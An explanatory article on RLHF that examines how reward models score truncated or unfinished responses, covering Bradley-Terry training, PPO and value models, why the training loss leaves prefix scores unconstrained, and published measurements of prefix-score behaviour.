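# How reward models score incomplete responses, and why it matters for RLHF

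## What does a reward model score, and how do unfinished responses reach it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers normally train the reward model on whole answers, but it returns a score for any piece of text, including an answer that breaks off mid-sentence. Several parts of RLHF training can end up using that score, so it matters whether it is meaningful.

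According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, the standard recipe has three stages and took its canonical form with OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model that only continues text learns to answer questions from example answers. They then collect human preferences and train the reward model on them. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards responses that score well.

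### Tokens, the EOS token and the length limit

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one and appends it to the text. The response is finished when the model samples the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which is also in the vocabulary.

The policy has to learn to end its responses with an EOS token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and appended an EOS token to every training summary. They warn against the common shortcut of using the same token as padding, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch the same length. The training code ignores padding, so it then ignores the EOS token too, and the resulting model often fails to stop.

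A model may never produce an EOS token, so every run also sets a length limit. For the Reddit summaries, the limit was 53 tokens, the length of the longest reference summary. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) used a limit of 1,024 tokens for general chat and reasoning. Models that reason at length before answering need a much higher limit. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports a limit of 80K tokens, later raised to 128K. A response that reaches the limit before its EOS token is truncated. It is a prefix, the first t tokens of a longer response.

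### How a reward model learns from pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person preferred. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers replace the output layer, which predicts the next token, with a small linear layer called the scalar head. This layer turns the model's internal vector at some position (the hidden state) into a single number, r(x, y), which is the score for response y.

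The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons, connects these numbers to preferences. It sets the probability that a person prefers the chosen response at

P = sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The gradient on each score has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly get a larger correction.

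The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing until it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues set a zero point after training by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Both responses in a pair are normally complete, so the loss never compares an unfinished response with its own completion or with another unfinished response. A model trained this way is called a sequence-level reward model.

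### Where the score is read

The network computes a hidden state at every position in the text, and the training code selects one of them. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the standard implementation, which uses the hidden state at the last non-padding token. In a finished response, that is the EOS token. Huang and colleagues find this token by locating the first padding token and stepping back one place. The loss applies only at that position. Earlier hidden states change during training because they feed into the last one, but the loss doesn't train the head's output at those positions towards a target.

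The head can also be applied at positions before the last token. Most language models are causal, meaning that the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state at token 40 of a 200-token response is therefore the same, apart from rounding, as if the response had stopped there. Applying the head at every position gives all the prefix scores in a single pass. Huang and colleagues report these scores for one summary. They start at −4.87 after the first token, reach 0.24 at the closing question mark and end at 0.65 at the EOS token, which is the only score PPO received.

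A bidirectional reward model cannot score every prefix of a response in one run, because each position draws on later tokens as well as earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of common reward models that runs from DeBERTa-v3-large, a bidirectional encoder with 350 million parameters, to models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. When DeBERTa reads a 200-token response, its hidden state at token 40 already carries information about tokens 41 to 200. Scoring the 40-token prefix requires cutting the text there and running the model again, so scoring all 200 prefixes takes 200 runs.

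With either design, a prefix can also get different scores depending on whether the code appends an EOS token before scoring. Without the token, the score comes from a position where the loss did not train the head. Appending it gives the head the kind of position it was trained on, but marks an unfinished answer as complete.

### One PPO step

PPO treats writing as a series of decisions. The state before token t is the prompt plus the partial response, and the action is the next token. Lambert's *Lecture 4* goes through the engineering details in code. Leaving those out, a single step runs as follows.

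1. The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each response, giving one number r(x, y).
3. The code compares the policy with a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. For each token it takes KL(t), the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference, and charges a penalty of β × KL(t). This discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. Huang and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both used β = 0.05 as their default.
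4. Every token gets a reward R(t) = −β × KL(t), and the last token gets r(x, y) on top. In a response that Huang and colleagues plot, the EOS token carries a score of 4.50 and the other entries are only KL penalties.
5. The code computes an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at that point.
6. The policy raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others. PPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from where it stood when the response was sampled.

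Step 5 needs a value model. Its output V(t) is a prediction, made from the prompt and the tokens before t, of the reward that the current policy will go on to receive. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines these predictions with the actual rewards:

δ(t) = R(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

V is zero after the last token. The discount γ is usually 1 in RLHF, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to later δs. For example, a three-token response might have a score of 2, no KL penalty, and values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 before its three tokens. Each δ is then 0.5, and with λ = 0.95 the advantages are 1.43, 0.98 and 0.5. The reward model supplied one number at the end, and the differences between the tokens came entirely from the value model's predictions for the bare prompt and two unfinished responses. At λ = 1 the later values cancel,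 and each advantage is the reward still to come minus V(t). At λ = 0 each advantage is just δ(t), which relies entirely on the next value prediction to estimate later reward. After each batch, the value model trains towards the returns that this procedure estimates.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many recent pipelines use instead of PPO, has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. GRPO therefore needs only one score per response, with no scores at intermediate tokens.

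### Reward models, value models and process reward models

Several kinds of model assign a number to a partial response, often with nearly identical architectures, but what the number means depends on the training data. The comparison below follows Lambert, who also includes the outcome reward model, which developers use mainly for reasoning problems.

| Model | What it predicts | Training signal | Where training applies |
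|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level reward model | Which whole response people prefer | Pairs of responses | Last token |
| Outcome reward model | Whether the final answer is correct | One right-or-wrong label, copied to every token | Every response token |
| Process reward model | Whether a reasoning step is correct | A label for each step | End of each step |
| Value model | Reward the current policy will go on to receive | Returns from the policy's own responses | Every response token |

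The value model's target changes as the policy trains. If the policy gets better at finishing a certain kind of argument, the correct value for the opening of that argument rises, even though the text is the same. A reward model normally stays frozen while the policy trains. A process reward model scores something narrower still, the correctness of each step. As Lambert notes, a step can be correct without putting the response on the right path.

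### How unfinished text gets scored

Unfinished text gets a score from a sequence-level reward model in four ways. The simplest is truncation. The response hits the length limit before producing an EOS token, so the code reads the score at the last real token, which may be only part of a word. Huang and colleagues call the reward of such a response undefined, and many pipelines replace it with a fixed low number, a method known as the EOS trick. Another way is through the value model, which is harder to notice because no response has to be cut off. Developers often start the value model as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions for every prefix are the reward model's prefix scores.

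The other two uses, dense reward and reward-guided decoding, are deliberate. A single reward at the end of a long response gives little information about which tokens contributed to it, a problem known as credit assignment. One remedy is dense reward, which gives a reward at many tokens or steps. A way to do this with little compute is to score successive prefixes and use each change in score as a reward. Reward-guided decoding does not train the policy. While the language model is writing, a program scores several possible next tokens or segments with the reward model and keeps the ones that score best, so nearly everything it scores is unfinished.

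### Where learned reward models are still in use

Much reinforcement learning on language models now uses no learned reward model. When a program can check the answer, developers use a verifiable reward instead. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a typical setup. A response earns 1 if the extracted answer matches the correct one and 0 if it is wrong or unreadable, and the code assigns that reward to the final token. A response cut off before its answer gets 0, so developers don't have to interpret a score for a half-finished derivation.

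But checkers cover only part of what developers want. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained purely on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers, and DeepSeek added example-based and preference-based training in the later stages of its successor. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward under one PPO recipe, with 5,000 prompts per run. A model trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model had a 61.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, while the best verifier-only run reached 35.1%. On the MATH500 mathematics test, the same chat-trained model scored 79.2%, against 79.8% for a model trained on mathematics with a verifier. The case for learned reward models is therefore strongest in open-ended conversation, which is mainly where they are still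 used. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a joint stage that sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task.

The reward model in these pipelines is often generative, meaning that it is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or verdict. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped scalar reward models altogether and uses a generative one for tasks that are hard to verify. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones, but Lambert's textbook says they tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks. A generative reward model can be given a truncated response, but it doesn't produce a score for every prefix in one pass.

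Scalar reward models are still used. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Yin and colleagues used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model with a value model and a limit of 3,072 tokens, and they placed the score on the last token. This is essentially the same setup as in early RLHF work.

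## What could a score for an unfinished response mean, and does training fix it?

Suppose a prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the response so far reads "Put the egg in boiling water and". The reward model scores those seven words. Whether the score is accurate depends on what it is supposed to measure, and there are at least three reasonable options.

Suppose the policy finishes the response in one of two ways. With probability 0.7 it gives a sensible cooking time, and the whole response scores 2. With probability 0.3 it recommends an hour, and the whole response scores −1. If the response ended at "and", the reader would have half an instruction, and the response might deserve −3.

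| Meaning of the prefix score | In the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone quality: the score if the response ended here | −3 | The text |
| Expected final score: the average over the policy's continuations | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1 | The text and the policy |
| Best reachable score: the score of the best possible completion | 2 | The text and the range of possible completions |

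The best reachable score is never below the standalone quality, because ending the response at once is one of the possible completions. It is also never below the expected final score, because a maximum is at least as large as an average. The expected final score can be higher than the standalone quality, as with the egg, or lower, as with a complete, correct answer that the policy tends to spoil by rambling.

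### The expected score depends on the policy

If training raises the probability of the sensible cooking time from 0.7 to 0.95, the expected final score of the same seven words rises from 1.1 to 1.85. The other two quantities do not change. PPO's value model is trained to predict the expected final score, so it has to be updated as the policy changes. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to score prefixes by their chance of ending in a correct answer, and they keep updating it on the policy's recent outputs for the same reason.

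A reward model trained once on a fixed set of preference pairs can't follow the policy in this way. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) points out that the continuations in such a dataset come from the people or models that wrote its responses. Even if the reward model predicted final scores perfectly on that data, its predictions would be for responses finished by those writers, and the policy in training may finish the same prefix quite differently.

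The expected score and the best reachable score can also rank prefixes in opposite orders. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. One prefix leads to a response scoring 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a response scoring 4. The second prefix has the higher expected score (4 versus 0), but the first has the higher best reachable score (6 versus 4). They argue for using the best reachable score because developers are trying to improve the language model, so a prefix shouldn't score badly just because the current model tends to finish it badly.

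This is partly right. Once the policy picks the good ending more than five times in six, the gamble's average also exceeds 4. But the maximum doesn't depend on how likely the good ending is. A response can nearly always recover from a bad opening with "Sorry, that was wrong" and an excellent answer. If every possible text counts as a completion, most prefixes have nearly the same best reachable score, so that score is little help in choosing the next token. PPO uses the average in any case, because an advantage is by definition a comparison with the current policy's average.

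The RLHF objective itself implies a figure between the two. Because of the KL penalty, the ideal policy doesn't always write the highest-scoring response. It is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, where β is the weight on the penalty. Sampling from that policy one token at a time requires scoring each prefix at

β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)],

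where the average E runs over the reference model's completions of the prefix. If the reference model finishes the egg recipe with the original probabilities, this comes to 1.66 at β = 1. At β = 0.05, a typical setting, it comes to 1.98. A weak penalty therefore pushes the ideal prefix score towards the best reachable score, and a strong one pushes it towards the reference model's expected score. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible completion. The number of completions grows exponentially with length, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, note.

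A similar choice comes up in mathematics, where the score measures correctness instead of preference. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process reward models that judge individual steps from those that estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer from a given prefix. The usual estimate of that chance is K/N, where K is the number of N sampled continuations that reach a correct answer. The paper's training data uses N = 16. If the true chance is 0.7, the standard error of K/N is then about 0.11, so sampling noise hides small differences between prefixes.

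*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels a prefix by whether its reasoning is correct so far. Once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it also counts as erroneous. A derivation with an error in its second line is therefore labeled erroneous from that line on, even if the policy corrects the error and reaches the right answer in nine continuations out of ten.

### What the loss leaves open

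None of these quantities appears in the loss that trains a sequence-level reward model. Rashid and colleagues (2024) prove in their Theorem 1 that a reward model minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on full sequences may assign any real number to any shorter prefix.

The proof splits the score of a response into a reward for each token, so a prefix score is the running total up to that point. Training constrains the total for the whole response, which can be divided among the tokens in many ways. Suppose a three-token response scores 2. The token rewards could be 0, 0 and 2, which makes the prefix scores 0 after one token and 0 after two. They could also be 1, 5 and −4, which makes the prefix scores 1 and 6. The loss is the same in both cases. In the proof, this appears as a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

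A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion. If any reward model minimises the loss, changing its output for a text that never occurs as a complete response in the data leaves the loss at its minimum, because the loss doesn't depend on that output.

The paper's example is a reward model that gives every token a reward of zero except the last, which gets the entire score. Such a model can rank finished responses perfectly, but it is useless for reward-guided decoding, which adds a multiple of the prefix score to the log-probability of each candidate token. Every candidate scores zero until the last token, so until then the program chooses exactly as it would without a reward model. The loss would also permit a worse model, one that ranks every pair of prefixes backwards.

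Reinforcement learning theory has a more general version of this result. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much an unlimited supply of comparisons can reveal about a reward function. Suppose people compare only whole trajectories, meaning complete runs from start to finish. Apart from rewards for events that can never happen, the comparisons then leave one kind of freedom, called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state that is zero once the run has ended, and at each step add

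Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward. (This takes the discount factor as 1.) Over a complete response the additions cancel, except for −Φ(prompt). Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so this last term drops out of the comparison. After only t tokens, however, the running total has shifted by Φ(prefix) − Φ(prompt), and Φ(prefix) can be anything.

Potential shaping never changes which policy is optimal, so the ambiguity is harmless to an algorithm that finds the best policy for the total reward. It matters when a program acts on the running total partway through, as reward-guided decoding does. Skalse and colleagues also prove that comparisons between fragments of trajectories would remove the ambiguity, which is a theoretical argument for training reward models on prefixes. Real preference data falls far short of the conditions in their proof, which assumes unlimited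 data and a particular pattern of human error, and allows comparisons as fine as a single step against no steps.

### From the loss to a trained network

Theorem 1 describes only what the loss permits, so the prefix scores of real reward models need not be random. The proof assumes that training can set each text's score independently of the others. But a neural network computes every score with the same weights, so an update that raises the score of one finished recipe also changes the scores of its prefixes and of other recipes, though not necessarily in a useful direction.

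A reward model begins as a language model, and pretraining has shaped its hidden state at every position to predict the text that follows. How a response is likely to continue partly indicates how good it will be, so a linear head might pick up some of this information without any training on prefixes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, make a similar argument and offer some evidence. They cut responses where the language model is uncertain about the next token, which tends to be where a new unit of meaning begins. An ordinary reward model was nearly as accurate at these cuts as on full responses, and its scores correlated more closely with the final scores than when responses were cut at fixed lengths. They conclude that at such points the reward model approximates the base model's value function, which is the expected final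 score if the base model writes the rest.

The evidence is compatible with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. A score that measured only the prefix's own quality would also correlate with the quality of the full answer, because the answer contains the prefix. Separating the two explanations would require sampling many continuations from each prefix and checking whether their average score matches the prefix score, not just whether the two scores rank the prefixes in the same order.

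A comparison by Nikulkov gives more direct evidence that the design of the network shapes prefix scores. Nikulkov took two kinds of reward model trained on the same pairs of whole responses and tested how often each could pick the preferred response from the first half of both. Standard models with a scalar head were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models in the style of direct preference optimization (DPO), which have no scalar head, were right 74% to 80% of the time. A DPO-style model's score is proportional to the response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under a reference model. This difference is a sum with one term per token, so every prefix has a running total by construction.

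Theorem 1 also applies to DPO-style models, because their loss constrains only the sum over the whole response. Gao and colleagues call the credit assigned to individual tokens "weakly identified" and warn that it may follow formatting or other surface features instead of the quality of a step. The loss doesn't prevent either kind of model from scoring prefixes badly, yet one kind did much better at the halfway point. The comparison isn't clean, because the learning rates and training software also differed and the DPO-style models were worse at ranking complete responses. Still, a gap of about 20 points or more in every pairing suggests that the way a network computes its score matters a great deal when the loss doesn't constrain prefix scores.

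Standard scalar models don't always do as badly as Nikulkov's. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 between the score of the first block of tokens and the final score, for a DeBERTa reward model on 50 prompts, which we wouldn't expect if the early scores were arbitrary.

### What the EOS token changes

With an EOS token, "Put the egg in boiling water and" is a finished response, and a very poor one. Its score is then most naturally read as standalone quality. Theorem 1 is about prefixes, so it no longer applies directly. But the reward model may have been trained on few responses that stop mid-sentence, in which case it has to generalise to give the fragment the low score it deserves.

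Until the EOS token appears, a response may still add something right or wrong. Nikulkov illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" A response that has reached "Rome" could end there or continue to "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia. Nikulkov scored these responses with a model trained to make its prefix scores predict the final score, and the wrong suffix lowered the score. Even in models of this kind, the prediction error didn't shrink to zero by the end of the text, because the EOS token often caused a large jump in the score. Nikulkov considers this reasonable behaviour. The EOS token rules out any further additions, whether right or wrong.

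An ordinary reward model can show a similar jump. In the summary that Huang and colleagues scored token by token, the score rose at the EOS token even though the wording had not changed. The score just before the EOS token is untrained, so the size of the jump has no settled meaning and is not evidence that the summary ended well.

Whether Theorem 1 applies to a prefix also depends on the EOS token. Suppose that "Rome" is a complete response in one training pair and the first word of a longer response in another. If the training text has no EOS tokens, or the code skips them as padding, the complete answer and the prefix are the same input. The loss then trains a single score for both, based on the quality of "Rome" as a complete answer, so the claim that a prefix can have any value is false for this one. Such a reward model also has no end marker to distinguish a finished answer from a longer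 one that has just reached a full stop.

If the training text does include EOS tokens, the loss trains the score at the EOS token after "Rome" and no longer directly constrains the score at "Rome" itself. A consistent end marker also makes it easy for a network to score zero until the end, as in the earlier example, since it only has to detect whether the current token is EOS. Including the token thus gives the final score a clear meaning but removes one of the few direct constraints on the scores before it.

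## What scores do reward models give to unfinished responses?

Theorem 1 says that the training loss leaves prefix scores almost free, so only measurement can show what they look like in practice. The simplest way is to score one text after every word. Lambert did this in 2024 with a reward model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and published the results in Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*. Each number is the score of the sentence up to that point:

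I (1.344) love (1.152) to (2.174) walk (−0.385) the (0.176) dog (2.305) , (1.619) what (−0.201) do (1.255) you (2.377) like (1.179) ? (1.298)

The score changes by 1.17 on average from one entry to the next, but the last score is only 0.05 below the first. The highest-scoring entry is "I love to walk the dog, what do you", which stops just before the verb and scores 1.08 higher than the finished question. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap would mean people prefer the fragment three times in four.

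The example covers only one sentence and one unnamed model, and the sentence reads more like a user's message than an answer. Lambert also expects that companies such as Anthropic and Google have much better reward models. He connects the example to the common practice in PPO training of giving truncated responses much less weight because incomplete responses have "wildly varied rewards". His post contains no other data on this, but other measurements also show large changes in score.

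### The trend along a response

Huang and colleagues scored one summary token by token, in a setup where the policy and the reward model each had about a billion parameters. The scores rise toward the end of the summary. The first six tokens score between −4.47 and −7.04, while the last four, "leave me alone?", score −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24. Most of the rise comes as the sentence closes, since the question mark raises the score by 2.07 and the EOS token after it adds only 0.41.

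The pattern extends beyond this summary. Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each, and report that scores before the EOS token were almost always negative for all their policies and reward models.

Li and colleagues also found that, on average, a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model gives higher scores to longer prefixes. They tested it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies in a dialogue. The trend was regular enough that they built it into their decoding method, which accepts a new segment more readily when the score so far is above a threshold. The threshold rises linearly with length, starting halfway between the score of the bare prompt and the target score for the finished response.

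A score may rise for at least two reasons. The reward model may give lower scores to unfinished text, or it may simply give higher scores to longer text. Li and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since the best scores among complete responses also rose with length.

### How much one token can matter

The score for Lambert's sentence falls by 2.56 points at "walk" and rises by 2.13 at "dog". Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) show in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that a single token can have effects of this size. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, mostly from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There are about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those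 built on Gemma.

In the smallest model, scores range from 4.56 for "LOVE" down to about −9.6 for slurs and words for violence. The average is −5.28, with a standard deviation of 1.40. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer scores "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and a fragment of computer code lowest, at −11.43. In all ten models, most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest.

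Some of these differences have little to do with the question. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word was. They suspect that this preference comes from the language models that the reward models were built on. If something similar happens in longer texts, part of the change in score from one prefix to the next depends on how common the last word is.

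These may not be scores of unfinished text. Christian and colleagues describe supplying each token as a response, which doesn't settle whether an end marker followed it. Without a marker, "LOVE" could be the first word of a longer answer, though it is a reasonable complete answer either way because the prompt asks for one word. The half-words and scraps of code are closer to what a length limit leaves behind, but a real truncated response has many good tokens before the broken one. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a score can depend on one token, but it doesn't establish what a typical prefix scores.

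### Ranking two unfinished responses

Swings in score over the course of a response would matter less if two responses to the same prompt had similar swings. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can still rank two responses after both are cut short. Using pairs from HH-RLHF, they found that the preferred response scored higher in 57% of pairs when only the first 5 tokens of each response were kept, and in 60% when the first 50 were kept. Guessing would give 50%.

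Xie and colleagues compare these figures with 100%, which would be perfect score consistency. Score consistency requires that if one complete response outscores another, each of its prefixes also outscores the other's prefix of the same length. No reward model could reach 100% on real data. Two responses may open with the same five tokens, so those prefixes tie, and the published formula counts a tie as a failure. The better response's advantage may also appear only later.

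Accuracy on complete responses is a fairer ceiling. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained a standard 8-billion-parameter reward model on the same dataset, and it chose the preferred complete response 68.2% of the time. The comparison is rough because the reward models differ, but it suggests that 50 tokens give more than half of the whole response's improvement over guessing. Nikulkov's standard models did slightly worse on half-length responses.

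Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, in place of human readers, to judge the fragments. The fragment these judges preferred came from the better complete response less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% of the time at 50 tokens. (A figure below 50% is odd for a choice between two options, and may mean that ties were counted as wrong answers.) The reward models, however, preferred the same fragment as the judges more than 65% of the time at every length.

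At 5 tokens, the reward models agreed with the language-model judges on which fragment was better more often than they picked the response that people preferred once both were complete. This is more consistent with scoring each fragment's standalone quality than with predicting the finished response's score. The evidence is weak, because the judges may share the reward models' preferences, and people might judge the fragments differently.

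The gap between the two prefixes' scores grows with length. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, reached 63% of its largest average gap by 15 tokens, while the much smaller DeBERTa took 35 tokens to get about as far. Xie and colleagues interpret a larger gap as greater confidence, but they measure its absolute size, so a three-point preference for the wrong prefix counts the same as a three-point preference for the right one. Accuracy rose by only three percentage points between 5 and 50 tokens, so a growing gap doesn't show that the ranking has become reliable.

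### Partial solutions in mathematics

Nath and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematics, where each solution has a correct or incorrect final answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama reward model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, then scored solutions cut off at various percentages of their length. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

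On complete solutions, the standard reward model reached an AUROC of 0.805 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 0.618 on MATH, which has harder competition problems. On partial solutions, with 50 sampled solutions per problem, AUROC generally rose as the model saw more of the solution, but sometimes dropped noticeably. For a second reward model, whose training also used its hidden states at intermediate tokens, AUROC rose more steadily and reached 0.852 on GSM8K and 0.708 on MATH for complete solutions.

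These figures are not directly comparable with those of Xie and colleagues. Each AUROC appears to cover one solution per problem, so it compares solutions to different problems. A reward model could therefore do better than chance without reading the solutions, just by giving lower scores when the problem looks hard. Such scores would not help a program choose between two partial solutions to the same problem.

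### Correlation with the final score

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports the closest agreement between the scores of unfinished and finished responses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 50 prompts from HH-RLHF in blocks of 32 tokens, up to a limit of 128. The correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. This means the partial scores ranked 71% of pairs in the same order as the final scores after one block, and 92% after three.

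The paper calls its scorer a process reward model, which would make the result less surprising, since developers train process reward models on intermediate steps. But for these prompts it used a version of DeBERTa that it describes as a general-purpose reward model fine-tuned on human preference data. The datasets it cites contain comparisons of whole responses. In the terms used here, this is a sequence-level reward model, so the result does count as evidence about ordinary reward models. One of those datasets is HH-RLHF itself, so the model had trained on the same kind of prompt. (The paper did use a real process reward model for mathematics, but these correlations don't include it.)

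Some of the correlation is automatic, because the final response contains the prefix. Suppose each of four blocks adds an independent random amount to the score, with the same spread each time. The correlation with the final score would then be 0.50 after one block, 0.71 after two and 0.87 after three, even if the amounts had nothing to do with quality. The reported 0.51 is almost equal to the first of these values, but the reported 0.97 is higher than the third, which suggests that late blocks changed the score less than early ones. Consistent with this, the paper also found that the variance of scores among the many candidates sampled for each block fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. Any response that finished within 96 tokens would also raise the correlation at the third block, because its score there is already its final score.

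The sample is also small. If each prompt contributed one response, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is about 0.27 to 0.69.

### Where the cut falls

Li and colleagues cut responses at points where the language model is uncertain about the next token, which gave segments of mostly under 20 tokens. These cuts did better than fixed-length cuts on HH-RLHF and on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with a different reward model.

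The rule for choosing where to cut a response may not matter much. When Li and colleagues guided a Mistral model by scoring its output at every full stop instead of using the uncertainty measure, GPT-4 rated the responses slightly higher, at 7.80 out of 10 against 7.66. This took 880 language-model calls per response, up from 568. The result suggests that the benefit comes from stopping at a natural boundary, not from the uncertainty measure.

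Scores in the middle of a word are especially unreliable. When the language model and the reward model use different tokenizers, a program has to convert the response to plain text and tokenize it again for the reward model. Li and colleagues noticed that this lowered the quality of responses from a method that scores after every token. They suspect this happens because adding one token to the response doesn't always add one token to the reward model's input.

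The cut points may also explain why Nikulkov and Li and colleagues seem to conflict. Nikulkov found that DPO-style models ranked half-length responses much better than ordinary reward models did, while Li and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model was more accurate at their cuts than a score based on DPO. Nikulkov cut each response at the halfway point, wherever that fell. A badly placed cut may hurt the accuracy of a standard scalar head more than that of a running total over tokens, though neither study tests this directly.

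### Why the results can all be true

It helps to think of a prefix score as a sum of four parts:

score = a + b + q + e

Here a depends only on the prompt, b on how far the response has got, q on the quality of what it contains so far, and e on exactly where it stops. This simplification shows what each kind of measurement detects.

Along a single response, a stays the same while b, q and e change. The swings Lambert reported look like large changes in e, and the long climb Huang and colleagues reported looks like b. When two responses to the same prompt stop at the same length, a and b cancel, so the ranking depends on q and e. Cutting at the end of a phrase should make e smaller. Scores can therefore move erratically along every response and still rank responses better than chance.

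In correlations across many prompts, however, a does not cancel. The Bradley-Terry loss never compares responses to different prompts, so a can be large. For example, responses to requests for help with a crime might all score lower than responses to requests for a recipe. Suppose a has a variance of 4 across prompts, and the rest of the prefix score and the rest of the final score each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The correlation is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, even though the prefix score cannot predict which of two responses to the same prompt will get the higher final score. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* appears to pool its 50 prompts in this way.

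The target differs as well. Xie and colleagues compare prefix scores with human choices, while the correlations compare a reward model with itself. Suppose prefix scores agree with final scores on the order of 71% of pairs, as they did after 32 tokens, and final scores agree with people 68% of the time, as in Nath and colleagues' test. If the two kinds of error are independent, the prefix picks the response that people prefer when both steps are right or both are wrong:

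0.71 × 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.32 = 0.58

Xie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57% at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. The close match is partly luck, because the inputs come from different models, but it shows that a correlation of 0.51 and an accuracy below 60% can reflect much the same behaviour.

### Which measurement matters for which use

| Use of the prefix score | What has to be right | Closest measurement |
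|---|---|---|
| Reward for a truncated response | Its level compared with finished responses | Scores before the EOS token (Huang and colleagues) |
| Starting point for a value model | Its level at every token, compared with the expected final score | Correlation with the final score, which ignores the level |
| Dense reward | The change from one prefix to the next | Word-by-word scores (Interconnects) |
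| Reward-guided decoding | The order of candidate continuations of one prompt | Agreement on pairs of prefixes (Xie and colleagues) |

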